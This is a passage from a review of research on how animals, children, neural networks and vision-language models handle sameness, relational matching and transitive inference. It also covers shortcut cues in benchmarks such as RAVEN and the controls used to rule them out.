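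Training on masked shapes removed this preference, but that network did not learn the experimenters' definition of "same" either. Although it had learned to use shape, it classified 47% of pairs as "same" when colour and shape matched but texture differed. None of its training pictures included a difference in texture.

Networks may favour such cues partly because they learn them faster. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained small networks to sort pictures into three classes. The class could be identified equally well from where scattered pixels tended to fall or from the combination of three small symbols in the picture. After training with both cues, one network scored 96% on pictures with only the scattered pixels and 33% (chance) on pictures with only the symbols.

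The same kind of network learned the symbols perfectly when they were the only cue, but it took an average of 849 passes through the training data, compared with 95 for the scattered pixels. When Wolnitza and Dellen made the pixel pattern misleading in 23% of the training pictures, the network's score on symbols alone rose to 85%, so a moderate amount of conflict during training was enough to make it learn the slower cue too. The symbol task did not involve sameness, and the networks were simple and not pretrained, so the result supports a general account of which cues networks learn more than a specific prediction about relations.

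Removing a cue from training may also have lasting effects. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) studies models that must track which attribute belongs to which object. In the text version of the task, each object appears at a fixed place in the sequence, so a model can rely on position. In pictures, objects can appear anywhere. The paper proposes that this forces the model to link attributes to objects by their content, and that the model keeps using this more robust strategy when it returns to text.

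### When the answer leaks out

Both forms of control depend on someone suspecting the cue. Another method is to hide the part of the problem needed to find the relation and train a network on what remains. If the network still does better than chance, what remains contains a cue, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

This method exposed a flaw in RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles from 2019. The puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of human reasoning in which the subject picks the missing figure in a three-by-three grid from eight options. The figures in the grid follow one or more rules. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021), Sheng Hu and colleagues trained networks on the eight options without the grid, and the networks scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

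The flaw arose because each wrong option in RAVEN differed from the correct figure in one attribute. Suppose the correct figure is a large grey triangle, and three wrong options have the wrong size, two the wrong shape and two the wrong colour. Five of the eight options are then large, six are triangles and six are grey. Picking the most common value of each attribute gives the correct answer without any knowledge of the rules.

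Hu and colleagues fixed this in I-RAVEN, a new version. They started with the correct figure and changed one attribute to make a second option, then changed another attribute in copies of both, and then a third in copies of all four. Each change splits the eight options evenly between the correct value and another, so the correct value is no longer the most common. Networks that saw only the options then scored close to chance. A network now needs the grid, although it could still use an unintended cue within it.

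Experimenters could apply the method to same-different tasks by training a network on only one object from each pair. The network should score 50%, but it might do better on Puebla and Bowers's scrambled shapes, because a scrambled polygon appears only in "different" pictures. This check can't detect shortcuts that involve both objects, such as matching colours or pixel overlap.

Language benchmarks contain similar surface cues that can give away the answer. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, on subjects such as spatial reasoning, causal judgement and law. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from features such as how often single words and pairs of adjacent words occurred in the question. These classifiers could not do the reasoning the benchmarks were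 meant to measure.

The benchmarks had different numbers of options, so Pacchiardi and colleagues measured success with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the classifier's accuracy and Pₑ is the accuracy expected from guessing. For example, a classifier that gets 80% on a two-choice test, where guessing would get 50%, has a kappa of 0.6. Kappa exceeded 0.2, their threshold for a detectable relationship, on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It was consistently above 0.6 on two, one about corporate lobbying and the other about spatial inferences.

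This shows that a shortcut is available, but not that language models use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 44 models on questions that the classifiers got right and questions they got wrong. They found moderate evidence that models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the questions the classifiers got right, but they point out that those questions might also be easier for a model that reasons properly. Changing the telltale words while keeping the problem the same would be a better test. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe earlier work in which the language model BERT relied on words such as "not" and did poorly when researchers manipulated them.

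### Preference, reliance and strength of control

Cue conflict and cue removal can also seem to disagree because they measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a network's preference, which is the cue it follows when two cues conflict, from its reliance, which is how much its success on ordinary pictures depends on each cue. Both differ from what the network encodes, since a network can answer based on texture while some of its layers still carry information about shape.

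Measuring reliance requires comparable controls. In earlier experiments on recognising objects in photographs, convolutional networks lost more accuracy when researchers disrupted shape than when they disrupted texture. This suggested that the networks relied more on shape, but the change to shape might simply have destroyed more useful information. Jiang and colleagues estimated how much damage each change did by measuring how well a fixed set of image features still separated the categories:

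SDI = 1 − J(changed)/J(clean)

J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, so an SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape. When they compared changes with similar SDI, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which reversed the earlier conclusion. The match in SDI is only approximate because the networks may use information that the fixed features miss.

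The same problem affects comparisons between cues in a same-different task. When Tartaglini and colleagues removed colour, the transformer trained from scratch lost 26.7 percentage points, which is good evidence that it needed colour. To show how much more it relied on colour than on shape, they would also have needed to remove shape information and check that the two changes made the pairs about equally hard to tell apart.

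## Can networks match one relation to another?

In relational match-to-sample, neither option contains anything from the sample, so a subject can't choose by looking for a familiar item, as it can in ordinary match-to-sample. This design excludes a whole class of cues, so the experimenter doesn't have to consider each one separately.

To match a pair of cups to a pair of keys, the subject has to judge whether the cups match, judge whether the keys match, and compare the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) draws this computation as a circuit. Two gates each output 1 if their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and a third gate does the same with the outputs of the first two. The third gate outputs 1 when both pairs match or both are mismatched, and it never receives the items themselves.

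The design doesn't prevent a subject from using shortcuts to judge each pair. A subject could compare only colours, as system C does, and still match the pairs correctly as long as items of the same colour are always identical. It could also choose the option whose variability is closest to the sample's. The number of items in each display affects how likely a subject is to use this second shortcut.

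### Sixteen items or two

In *Discriminating the relation between relations* (2001), Fagot, Wasserman and Young taught two baboons to match displays of 16 pictures. If the sample pictures were all the same, the baboon had to pick the option whose pictures were all the same, even though none of those pictures appeared in the sample. Both learned the task and succeeded with samples made from new pictures. In the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Cognition*, Anthony Wright found it hard to avoid concluding that they had matched one relation to another.

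But when Fagot and colleagues changed the number of sample pictures and mixed identical pictures with different ones, the results suggested that entropy, or how varied the pictures in a display are, strongly influenced the baboons' choices. A baboon can always be right by picking the display that is about as varied as the sample, without judging whether any two pictures match.

The gap in entropy between "same" and "different" displays shrinks from 4 bits with arrays of 16 icons to 1 bit with pairs. An animal can easily fail to respond to a gap that small. Young and Wasserman's pigeons, trained on 16-icon arrays, called two different icons "same". Success with pairs is therefore better evidence than success with arrays, although an animal could still choose the right option by using variability.

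Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, tried to separate the two strategies. They tested eight baboons that could already match pairs and eight people. All learned to match displays of four shapes, for example AAAA to BBBB rather than CDEF. The experimenters then used samples that mixed identical and different shapes, while the options were still four identical shapes or four different ones. On these trials the baboons got food 80% of the time whatever they chose, so they could not learn a correct answer.

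| Sample | Entropy | Nearer option by entropy | What baboons and people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAB | 0.81 bits | all the same | mostly all different |
| AABB | 1 bit | neither | mostly all different |
| AABC | 1.5 bits | all different | mostly all different |

The two species' answers correlated at 0.998. Both chose less consistently on AAAB, and chose at chance when the odd shape was at either end of the row. Flemming and colleagues call this the first conclusive demonstration that animals other than apes solve such problems by category.

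The result rules out the possibility that a baboon simply picks the option nearer in entropy, but not that it learned a cutoff during its earlier training with pairs. Pairs have an entropy of either 0 bits or 1 bit, so a natural cutoff would be 0.5 bits, and all three mixed samples lie above that. A display with less than 0.5 bits, such as 15 identical icons and one odd one, would be a better test.

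### Which animals match pairs?

Premack's chimpanzees succeeded after learning tokens for "same" and "different". Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, found that three chimpanzees with no language training did as well as Sarah, which had language training and practice with analogies. Thompson and colleagues concluded that success depends on experience with tokens that consistently stand for abstract relations, not on language itself. Christie and Gentner (2014), in *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task*, report that chimpanzees have passed in as few as 32 trials, but only with such symbolic training.

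Baboons can match relations without tokens, but few do, and it takes far longer. *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons* (Fagot and Thompson, 2011) reports that 6 of 29 baboons learned to match pairs of shapes, and 5 of those 6 then succeeded with new shapes.

In one of the tasks described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*, a wrong option reused a shape from the sample. If the sample was two triangles, a baboon might have to choose two squares over a triangle and a circle. One baboon needed 17,900 trials to learn the task, and another needed 15,400. When they relearned it a year later, they needed 3,900 and 1,700. They had evidently retained something, though part of it may have been general practice with the procedure.

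Christie and Gentner also report that rhesus monkeys failed even after practice with same-different tasks, and they list pigeons among the animals that can't do relational matching. Their evidence about pigeons is weaker than it seems, because the birds in the experiment they cite (Young and Wasserman, 1997) sorted single displays and never had to match one display to another. Geiger and colleagues cite a later study by Robert Cook and Edward Wasserman (2007) as evidence that pigeons can extend "same" and "different" to new items.

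Two hooded crows had the most surprising success, reported in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues, 2015). The crows had learned only to match identical stimuli, by colour, shape or number of items. The experimenters then tested them with pairs, in sessions of 48 trials. On 36 trials, one option repeated the sample's sizes, shapes or colours, and only that choice earned a mealworm. On the other 12, only the relation could guide the choice, and either option earned a mealworm so that the crows would not learn the rule from the test.

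The crows completed three such series, on size, shape and colour. In the first session of each, the two birds together chose the relational match on 56 of 72 trials, or 78%. This was no worse than their 73% on trials with an identical option. An opaque screen hid the experimenter and the bird from each other, which ruled out the kind of signal Hans had used.

The crows' accuracy didn't rise over the eight sessions of each series, so they don't seem to have been learning the rule during the test. However, the 36 other trials rewarded them for matching pairs alike in both content and relation, which may have encouraged relational choices from early on. The crows could also have picked the pair that looked as uniform as the sample, because Smirnova and colleagues did not use mixed displays. The study is strong evidence that these birds responded to more than the individual items, but weaker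 evidence that they had categories for "same" and "different".

Smirnova and colleagues suggest that identity matching gave the crows a broad concept of sameness, and that long experience with sameness can replace a symbol for it. In *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues report that Amazon parrots also matched relations without training on the task. This somewhat supports the suggestion, since it makes the two crows look less exceptional.

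### Children and the object match

Preschool children often answer "duckling" when asked "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?", while older children answer "cub" (*Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees*). Psychologists call this change the relational shift. Children also pass Premack's tasks in his order of difficulty as they grow older, with relational matching last.

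The age at which children succeed at relational matching depends on the procedure. Geiger and colleagues point out that infants have succeeded in some of these tasks, while preschoolers struggle with one that seems similar.

One important difference between versions of the task is whether the wrong option looks like the sample. In the classic task it doesn't, as Christie and Gentner note, so a child who misses the relation can only guess and should score about 50%. If the wrong option is an object match, the same child will tend to choose it and score below 50%. A child who notices the relation but thinks the objects matter more will do the same, so a low score in this version isn't enough to show that the child can't see the relation.

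### Equality of equalities

Early experiments with networks avoided the problem of seeing the objects. Geiger and colleagues gave their network a list of numbers for each object instead of a picture. They wanted to settle a debate from around 2000, when the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that common kinds of network could not learn a general rule for identity.

Geiger and colleagues agreed that the networks in that debate had failed, but blamed the form of the input. Many of those networks used a localist code, in which every object has its own input unit, set to 1 for that object and 0 for all others. A new object's unit stays at 0 throughout training, so its weights never change. When the object finally appears, those weights are still at their random starting values, so the network's answer is arbitrary.

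In a distributed code, each object is a pattern across all the units, such as ten random numbers. Every weight then takes part in training and also applies to new objects. Geiger and colleagues show that a small network can compute equality exactly from such inputs. For two objects a and b, its hidden units compute ReLU(aᵢ − bᵢ) and ReLU(bᵢ − aᵢ) for each number i, where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The sum of all these units is

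Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|

This is 0 if the objects are equal and positive if they differ. Trained networks became nearly perfect on pairs of entirely new objects after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. They learned faster when Geiger and colleagues first adjusted the lists by training another network to read properties from them, such as whether an object was blue. This pretraining gave the numbers some structure, but the networks also succeeded with random lists.

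In the harder task, the network received two pairs and had to report whether both had the same relation. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000, or more than 10,000 if the inputs were pretrained.

Geiger and colleagues then took a network trained only to judge single pairs and used it three times, once for each pair and once to compare the two results. It scored above chance without any training on the harder task and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. They compare the network to the chimpanzees and crows that had earlier training with sameness. The comparison is only partly fair, because the researchers connected the three copies by hand, so the network did not have to learn that it should compare the two results, which may be the hardest step for an animal.

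Two "different" pairs remained the hardest case, and the subtraction method suggests why. Every "same" pair produces hidden units that are all 0, while each "different" pair produces its own pattern of differences. A network that compared these patterns directly would therefore match two "same" pairs but not two "different" pairs. Premack had described the same obstacle in animals that mentally lay one thing on top of another. The network needs a further step that gives all "different" pairs a common label.

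### Relational matching from pictures

These networks received objects that were already separate, and identical objects were always represented by identical numbers. Puebla and Bowers instead gave their seven networks pictures. In the relational matching task, each picture had a sample pair at the top and two option pairs at the bottom. They also devised a second-order same-different task, in which the network classified two pairs as having the same relation or different relations. This task requires the same comparison with four objects instead of six.

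The networks trained on 98,000 pictures for the second-order task and 196,000 for relational matching, all with random outlines. The table shows their average accuracy on the 13 unfamiliar sets, with the earlier same-different results for comparison.

| Network | Same-different | Second-order same-different | Relational matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT | 72.7% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| GAMR | 79.8% | 72.3% | 69.2% |
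| ResNet-50 | 68.9% | 66.3% | 62.6% |
| OCRAbs | 73.9% | 65.4% | 62.5% |
| OCRA | 75.9% | 60.7% | 55.5% |
| SA-RN | 67.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| RViT | 67.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |

The low scores have different causes. SA-RN and RViT learned the simpler tasks but not the two harder ones, where they scored about 50% even on new pictures of the kind they had trained on. They failed because of the added comparison. OCRA learned the harder tasks only partly, scoring 75.8% and 63.4% on the same kind of test.

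CLIP-ViT, by contrast, lost only two percentage points between same-different and relational matching. Suppose a network judged each pair correctly 72.7% of the time, with its errors spread evenly. It would compare two pairs correctly when both judgements were right or both were wrong, which is about 60% of the time. CLIP-ViT did better than that, presumably because it was very accurate on some sets and close to guessing on others. Its main difficulty with unfamiliar shapes was probably judging whether two of them matched, and matching the relations added little further difficulty.

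Puebla and Bowers concluded that separating the objects in a picture is not enough to produce relational reasoning. The results support this, since only two specialised networks, GAMR and CLIP-ViT, beat ResNet-50 at relational matching. Training on nine kinds of shape did not solve the problem either. GAMR, the best network in that experiment, transferred worst on the two second-order tasks.

### A nonsense word for a pattern

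Puebla and Bowers trained each network on the task. Minegishi and colleagues instead tested vision-language models without further training. They showed each model two sample pictures, called both by a nonsense word such as "XXX", and asked which of two other pictures was also an XXX. One option continued the samples' colour and size pattern with a new shape, and the other was an object match.

The standard test has three objects in each picture. Three colours in three positions give 27 colour sequences, and three sizes give 27 size sequences, so there are 27 × 27 = 729 trials. Colour and size both vary in 576 trials, only one varies in 144, and neither varies in 9. With so few colours and sizes, the relational match often has to reuse some from the samples. It never reuses their shapes, so none of its objects is identical to one in the samples.

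Every model received each trial twice, with the relational match first as Image A and then as Image B, so a preference for one letter cancels out. In one condition the model had to give only its final answer, and in the other it was told to think step by step first. The table gives the share of trials on which each model chose the relational match.

| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
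|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3-2B | 50% | 46% |
| InternVL3-8B | 29% | 52% |
| InternVL3-14B | 54% | 91% |
| InternVL3-38B | 100% | 99% |

These rates exclude answers that the researchers could not classify, and some results for Anthropic's Claude models with reasoning also exclude trials lost to technical failures.

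Minegishi and colleagues compare larger models' greater tendency to choose relational matches to the relational shift in children. The InternVL3 results follow a pattern resembling this shift. The 2B model had no overall preference, the 8B model preferred the object match, and the 38B model always chose the relational match. But these are separate models, so the sequence doesn't show that any one model goes through such stages as it learns.

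### Is it the relation that attracts the models?

The relational match's uniform shape is one cue that could have led the models to choose it. When the control described earlier removed this cue, the largest change among the six models was InternVL3-38B's drop from 100% to 98.1%. This is good evidence that the strongest models don't need the shape cue when they answer directly.

The control did not cover written reasoning, and it did not include GPT-5.4-mini or any Claude model. Minegishi and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with an answer from Claude Opus 4.6 that mentions "three identical shapes arranged in a row". The description is correct for that trial, where colour and size are also uniform, but a model that checked only for identical shapes could use the same reasoning on every standard trial. Claude Haiku 4.5's jump to 100% may therefore be partly due to shape.

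Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the relational match on 99% of trials in which only size varied within each sample, and on 63% when only colour varied. Its overall rate of 43% implies that it did so on only about a third of trials in which both varied. The model may have scored highly on the size trials without tracking the size pattern. If one sample is all red and the other all blue, an object match that combines their objects has mixed colours, and the model may have rejected it for that reason.

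Minegishi and colleagues also added random noise to the colour and size of each object. At the strongest level, Gemma-4-26B's score fell from about 100% to 92%, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B's from about 75% to 50%. They attribute the drops to sensitivity to small visual changes that leave the categories of colour and size intact. It is doubtful that the colour categories stay intact at the strongest levels, where a green object could look lime or yellow, and if two "green" objects no longer have the same colour, part of the relation is lost.

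A separate test on Gemma-4-E4B avoids this problem by changing only the objects' sizes and keeping each object within its original size category, so a small object remained small. The relational rate still fell, from 78% to 69%. This suggests that the model's judgement depends partly on exact sizes, although 120 trials at each noise level are too few to estimate the drop precisely.

### Matching by number

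The strongest models scored at or near 100% on the standard trials, so those trials couldn't distinguish among them. Minegishi and colleagues therefore added a test in which the pictures shared only the number of objects. For example, if the samples showed three red squares and three blue triangles, the relational match would be three green circles and the object match would be five red squares. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match on 99% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 on 93% and GPT-5.4 on 82.5%.

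Larger open models again did better than smaller ones. InternVL3's score rose from 26% with the 8B model to 98% with the 38B model, while Gemma-4's rose only from 27% to 57%. Gemma-4-26B had scored nearly 100% on the colour and size patterns, so success with one relation did not guarantee success with another.

This may not be a harder version of the same ability. The number of objects can be determined from a single picture, so the subject can match numbers without comparing relations. Smirnova and colleagues treated matching by number as part of the crows' identity training. A model might also choose the five red squares because it miscounted, or because identical objects influenced its choice more than the right number did. Asking each model to count the objects in each picture would help distinguish these explanations.

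### What a preference can show

Minegishi and colleagues treat the relational rate as a measure of bias, not accuracy. The prompt doesn't specify whether the nonsense word refers to the pattern or to the objects, so choosing the object match isn't a mistake.

If a model chooses the relational match nearly 100% of the time, something about that match outweighs a strong resemblance between objects. This is a demanding test when controls have removed cues such as uniform shape. A low rate is harder to interpret because the model may represent the relation and still choose the option with similar objects. This is a real possibility, since Minegishi and colleagues found signs of both kinds of match in the internal activity of several models.

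A rate of 50% is the least informative because it could come from guessing, from choosing the relation on half the trials, or from always answering "Image A". Always answering "Image A" gives exactly 50% when every trial appears in both orders, and some of the open models had a strong bias towards "A".

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the relation much more often when prompted to reason in writing, without further training. The low rates in their direct answers therefore understated what they could do, unless the reasoning led them to rely on shape. Another possibility is that reasoning changed how they interpreted the question, not how well they detected the pattern.

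An experimenter could separate ability from preference by replacing the object match with a wrong option made of new objects, as in the classic task. The trials should use the same patterns as before, and both options should have a single shape. If GPT-5.4-mini chose the relational match on nearly all of these trials, its 32% would reflect a preference for familiar objects. If it stayed near 50%, it would probably have failed to detect the pattern when answering directly.

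No published results on this task seem to cover newer models. Repeating the standard trials with them would reveal little, since GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already choose the relation every time. A more informative test would combine relational matching with Puebla and Bowers's difficult shapes, where a "different" pair might be a zigzag and its mirror image. The model would then have to judge each pair exactly and compare the pairs with each other. Testing it on single pairs as well would show whether any errors came from the judgement or the comparison.

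## Do tests of inferred order reveal a relation or only learned values?

A subject can pass tests of relations such as "larger than" and "ranks above" by giving each item a value and choosing the item with the higher value. This strategy doesn't work for sameness, because no single item is "the same" by itself. Researchers have long disagreed about whether animals that pass tests of order have learned a relation or only a set of values.

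### Transposition

Suppose an animal learns to choose the larger of two squares, then sees that square beside an even larger one. If it picks the new square, it has shown transposition, apparently because it learned "choose the larger" instead of "choose this square". In 1937, the psychologist Kenneth Spence showed that an animal could do this without representing which square is larger. On his account, the animal develops a tendency to approach the rewarded size and a tendency to avoid the unrewarded one, and both spread to similar sizes. The animal picks the square it has the stronger net tendency to approach.

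In the table's invented example, the experimenter rewards size 5 but not size 4. Each tendency is 10 at its own training size and falls to 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1 over the next five steps.

| Size | Approach | Avoidance | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (unrewarded) | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 5 (rewarded) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

This animal picks 6 over 5 and 7 over 6, as if it were following a rule to choose the larger size, but it also picks 7 over 8 and 8 over 9, which reverses that rule. It responds most strongly to size 7, although only size 5 earned a reward. *Assigning Function to Adult-Born Neurons* calls this effect peak shift and attributes it to the new stimulus being further from the unrewarded one.

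Pairs far from the training sizes are therefore the more informative test. According to *Is Generalization General?*, researchers usually take responses that weaken farther from the training stimuli as a sign of similarity, and responses that keep rising as a sign of a rule. But responses could keep rising without a rule. If the generalization curves are broader, the reversal might lie beyond the largest size tested. An animal could also learn values that rise steadily with size, which would give the right answer for every pair.

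### Five items and the pair B–D

In transitive inference, a subject that knows A ranks above B and B above C works out that A ranks above C. Experimenters can use arbitrary patterns as the items so that their appearance doesn't show the order. Three items are too few for a good test, because a subject could choose A over C just because A has always been right and C always wrong.

*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes how Bryant and Trabasso solved this problem in research with children. Piaget had assumed that children could not make such inferences until about age seven, but Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children simply forgot the premises. They trained the children extensively on four pairs of rods, which let them test pairs that included neither end item.

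Allen's *Transitive inference in animals* describes the version of the test that became standard for animals. The animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E.

| Item | Earns food when paired with | Earns nothing when paired with |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | – |
| B | C | A |
| C | D | B |
| D | E | C |
| E | – | D |

B and D have never appeared together, and each is the correct choice in one of its two training pairs. Counting the pairs in which each is correct gives no reason to prefer either, but rats, pigeons and monkeys reliably choose B.

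Reward history can still favour B, because the animal's mistakes affect how often each choice is rewarded. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* explains that an animal may rarely choose B over A, since A is clearly the better option, but may often choose D over C. Suppose an animal gets 100 trials with each pair and chooses correctly on 90 when the pair includes an end item and on 70 when it doesn't. It then chooses B 80 times and gets food on 70 of them, or 87.5%. It chooses D 120 times and gets food on 90, or 75%. An animal that tracked these success rates would pick B over D without inferring their order.

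B might also gain value from appearing beside A, which is always rewarded. Allen describes a test of this idea with two unconnected pairs. Pigeons got food every time they chose A over B, and half the time when they chose C over D. They never got food for choosing B or D, and nothing linked the two pairs into an order, but they still preferred B to D.

Allen suggests using seven items and testing C against E, whose immediate neighbours have equivalent reward histories. A defender of value transfer could reply that A's value passes to B and then to C. This explanation becomes less plausible with each extra step, although critics may disagree about how many steps are too many.

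### Setting reward against the order

Experimenters can also change the rewards directly. *Mutations in neuroligin-3* describes an experiment in which animals received extra training on D over E. This should have raised D's value, but the animals still chose B over D.

Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, used lists of seven pictures, A to G, and began each list with a block of trials on F and G alone. The early rewards for choosing F did not disrupt learning of the whole list. The monkeys came to prefer new pictures to F, which Jensen and colleagues see as evidence that the monkeys had learned something general about the task. However, the monkeys had completed many sessions, so they may have learned only that new pictures usually ranked above the one rewarded in the opening block. People new to the task briefly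 favoured F over new pictures.

A later experiment made reward a misleading cue throughout. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, trained four macaques on neighbouring pairs from lists of seven photographs, then tested them on all 21 pairs. In the reversed condition, a correct choice of A earned one drop of water, B earned two, and so on up to six for F. If a monkey at first chooses at random between neighbours, B earns two drops against C and none against A, an average of one drop per choice, while D averages two and F averages three. Average reward therefore favours the wrong photograph in most pairs.

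The monkeys nevertheless learned to choose correctly well above chance. Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to a program that learns the average reward for each picture. In the reversed condition, the program never exceeded 60% accuracy, whatever its settings, even after almost 2,000 trials with all the pairs.

Evidence that the monkeys inferred the order before practising the new pairs is weaker. On the first trial with each of the six critical pairs, which excluded end items and training pairs, their accuracy in the reversed condition was close to chance. But each estimate used only six trials per monkey, and a statistical model that used later trials suggested accuracy had started above chance. Reward size also slowed learning and affected which pairs the monkeys got wrong. Jensen and colleagues conclude that two systems, one based on reward and one on the order, probably work together.

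The experiment rules out choices based only on average reward. But a monkey could also learn a value for each picture from whether choosing it was correct, regardless of how many drops the choice earned.

### The distance effect

Animals and people usually do better when two items are further apart in the order, so B–F is easier than B–D. This is called the symbolic distance effect. We would expect the opposite from a subject that worked through the premises one at a time, since a more distant pair requires more steps and allows more mistakes.

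A subject that places items along a line would show the effect. Jensen and colleagues model each item's position as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On each trial, the subject draws a position from each curve and picks the item with the higher one. It also guesses on a share θ of trials, so the probability of choosing B over D is

P = θ/2 + (1 − θ)Φ((μ_B − μ_D)/√(σ_B² + σ_D²))

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to the value in brackets. If neighbouring items are one unit apart, every σ is 1 and the subject never guesses, it gets 76% of neighbouring pairs right, 92% of pairs two steps apart and over 99% of pairs four steps apart.

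Jensen and colleagues used the monkeys' errors to estimate where each picture lay on this line. In the reversed condition, from the third training session onward, evenly spaced positions fitted the choices better than average rewards did. This supports an ordered representation, but not a specifically spatial one, because any graded values with some noise would produce the same effect.

Animals may also use different strategies. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* finds that reward associations alone cannot explain some hens' choices, and suggests that strategy varies mainly between individuals. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* attributes bees' choices to the reward associations of the odours. Success on B–D by one species is therefore weak evidence of how another species would solve it.

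### Testing GPT-4o

*Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should evaluate language models with methods from animal cognition, and uses transitive inference as its example. Its review draft describes two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In the first experiment, each prompt stated how the two items in each of the six neighbouring pairs from a list of seven were related, using either "bigger" or the symbol ">". The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in reverse order, or random strings of eight characters. The experimenters then asked about every possible pair.

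The second experiment was closer to an animal study. After an introduction that explained the procedure, GPT-4o chose between two neutral words on each trial and received the reply "correct" or "incorrect". It had ten trials with each of the six neighbouring pairs. The experimenters then tested it on new pairs of the same words, and repeated the whole procedure ten times with different pairings.

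| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple questions about A–C or B–D | 100% |
| Animals in true size order | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse size order | 78% |
| Words learned from feedback | 40% |

The lower score for reversed animals suggests that GPT-4o's knowledge of real sizes interfered with its use of the order given in the prompt. Its success with random strings shows that it could often combine stated relations without such knowledge, although the overall score includes pairs stated in the prompt.

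In the second experiment, GPT-4o learned each training pair within three to five trials but performed at chance on the new pairs. Rane and colleagues conclude that it lacks a generalisable ability for transitive inference. However, the draft describes this test inconsistently. It says the test excluded end items but reports distances of up to six steps, and only the end items, A and G, are six steps apart.

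The result supports the narrower conclusion that GPT-4o did not use this feedback to infer an order. The feedback did not establish that an order existed, since a set of separate preferences would fit it equally well. Animals face the same ambiguity and still choose B, which may be due to differences in how they and GPT-4o store what they learn.

### How ordinary learning produces ranks

Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, showed that many standard learning models choose B over D even though nobody builds an idea of order into them. The simplest case is a model that processes the two items separately and adds their contributions. It learns a rank r for each item, and its output for a pair is

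f(j, k) = r_j − r_k

A positive output means "choose j". If training pushes the output towards 1 for A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E, the model can fit all four pairs with the ranks 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Its output for B–D is then 1 − (−1) = 2, compared with 1 for neighbouring items. This larger output explains the distance effect.

Items with the same average reward can have different ranks. B and D each win one training pair and lose the other, but B loses only to A, which always wins, and D beats only E, which always loses. A model that fits all the results together therefore ranks B higher, much as a chess rating takes account of a player's opponents. *Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (2026) shows that least-squares estimation, a basic statistical method, also produces an order and a distance effect without assuming either.

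Most networks also represent particular combinations of items. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, add a term t for this:

f(j, k) = r_j − r_k + t_jk

The term t_jk works like a memory of one training pair and is 0 for pairs the model has not seen. Many learning methods favour small weights, which here means keeping the following cost low:

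C = 2/(1 − α) × Σr² + 1/α × Σt²

The conjunctivity factor, α, measures how far the inputs represent pairs as units instead of as two separate items. At α = 1, the model can only memorise pairs and has no basis for choosing between B and D. At any lower value, the model's choices depend partly on rank, so it chooses B. A typical network with one hidden layer has an α of about 0.15.

This derivation assumes that the network's representation of the items stays fixed and that all pairs of items are equally similar. Lippl and colleagues found that networks that substantially change their representations during training generalise poorly on this task. Learning can therefore produce an order without any special mechanism, but not in every network.

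Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found similar ranks in small transformers trained on neighbouring pairs from lists of 10, 15 or 20 items. The networks represented the items roughly along a line, and with 15 items, position on the line correlated at 0.96 with true rank. The networks were also more confident about distant pairs. However, Singh's results come from the point in training when each network did best on distant pairs, and both its accuracy and the linear arrangement of the items deteriorated afterwards.

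Ranks also lead to predictable mistakes. Cheng and Lippl trained models on an order of nine items with one exception, in which the sixth item beat the fourth. Because the fourth beats the fifth and the fifth beats the sixth, the exception creates a loop that no set of ranks can represent. The theory predicts that memorising the exception can distort the ranks of other items, so that the model wrongly puts the seventh above the third.

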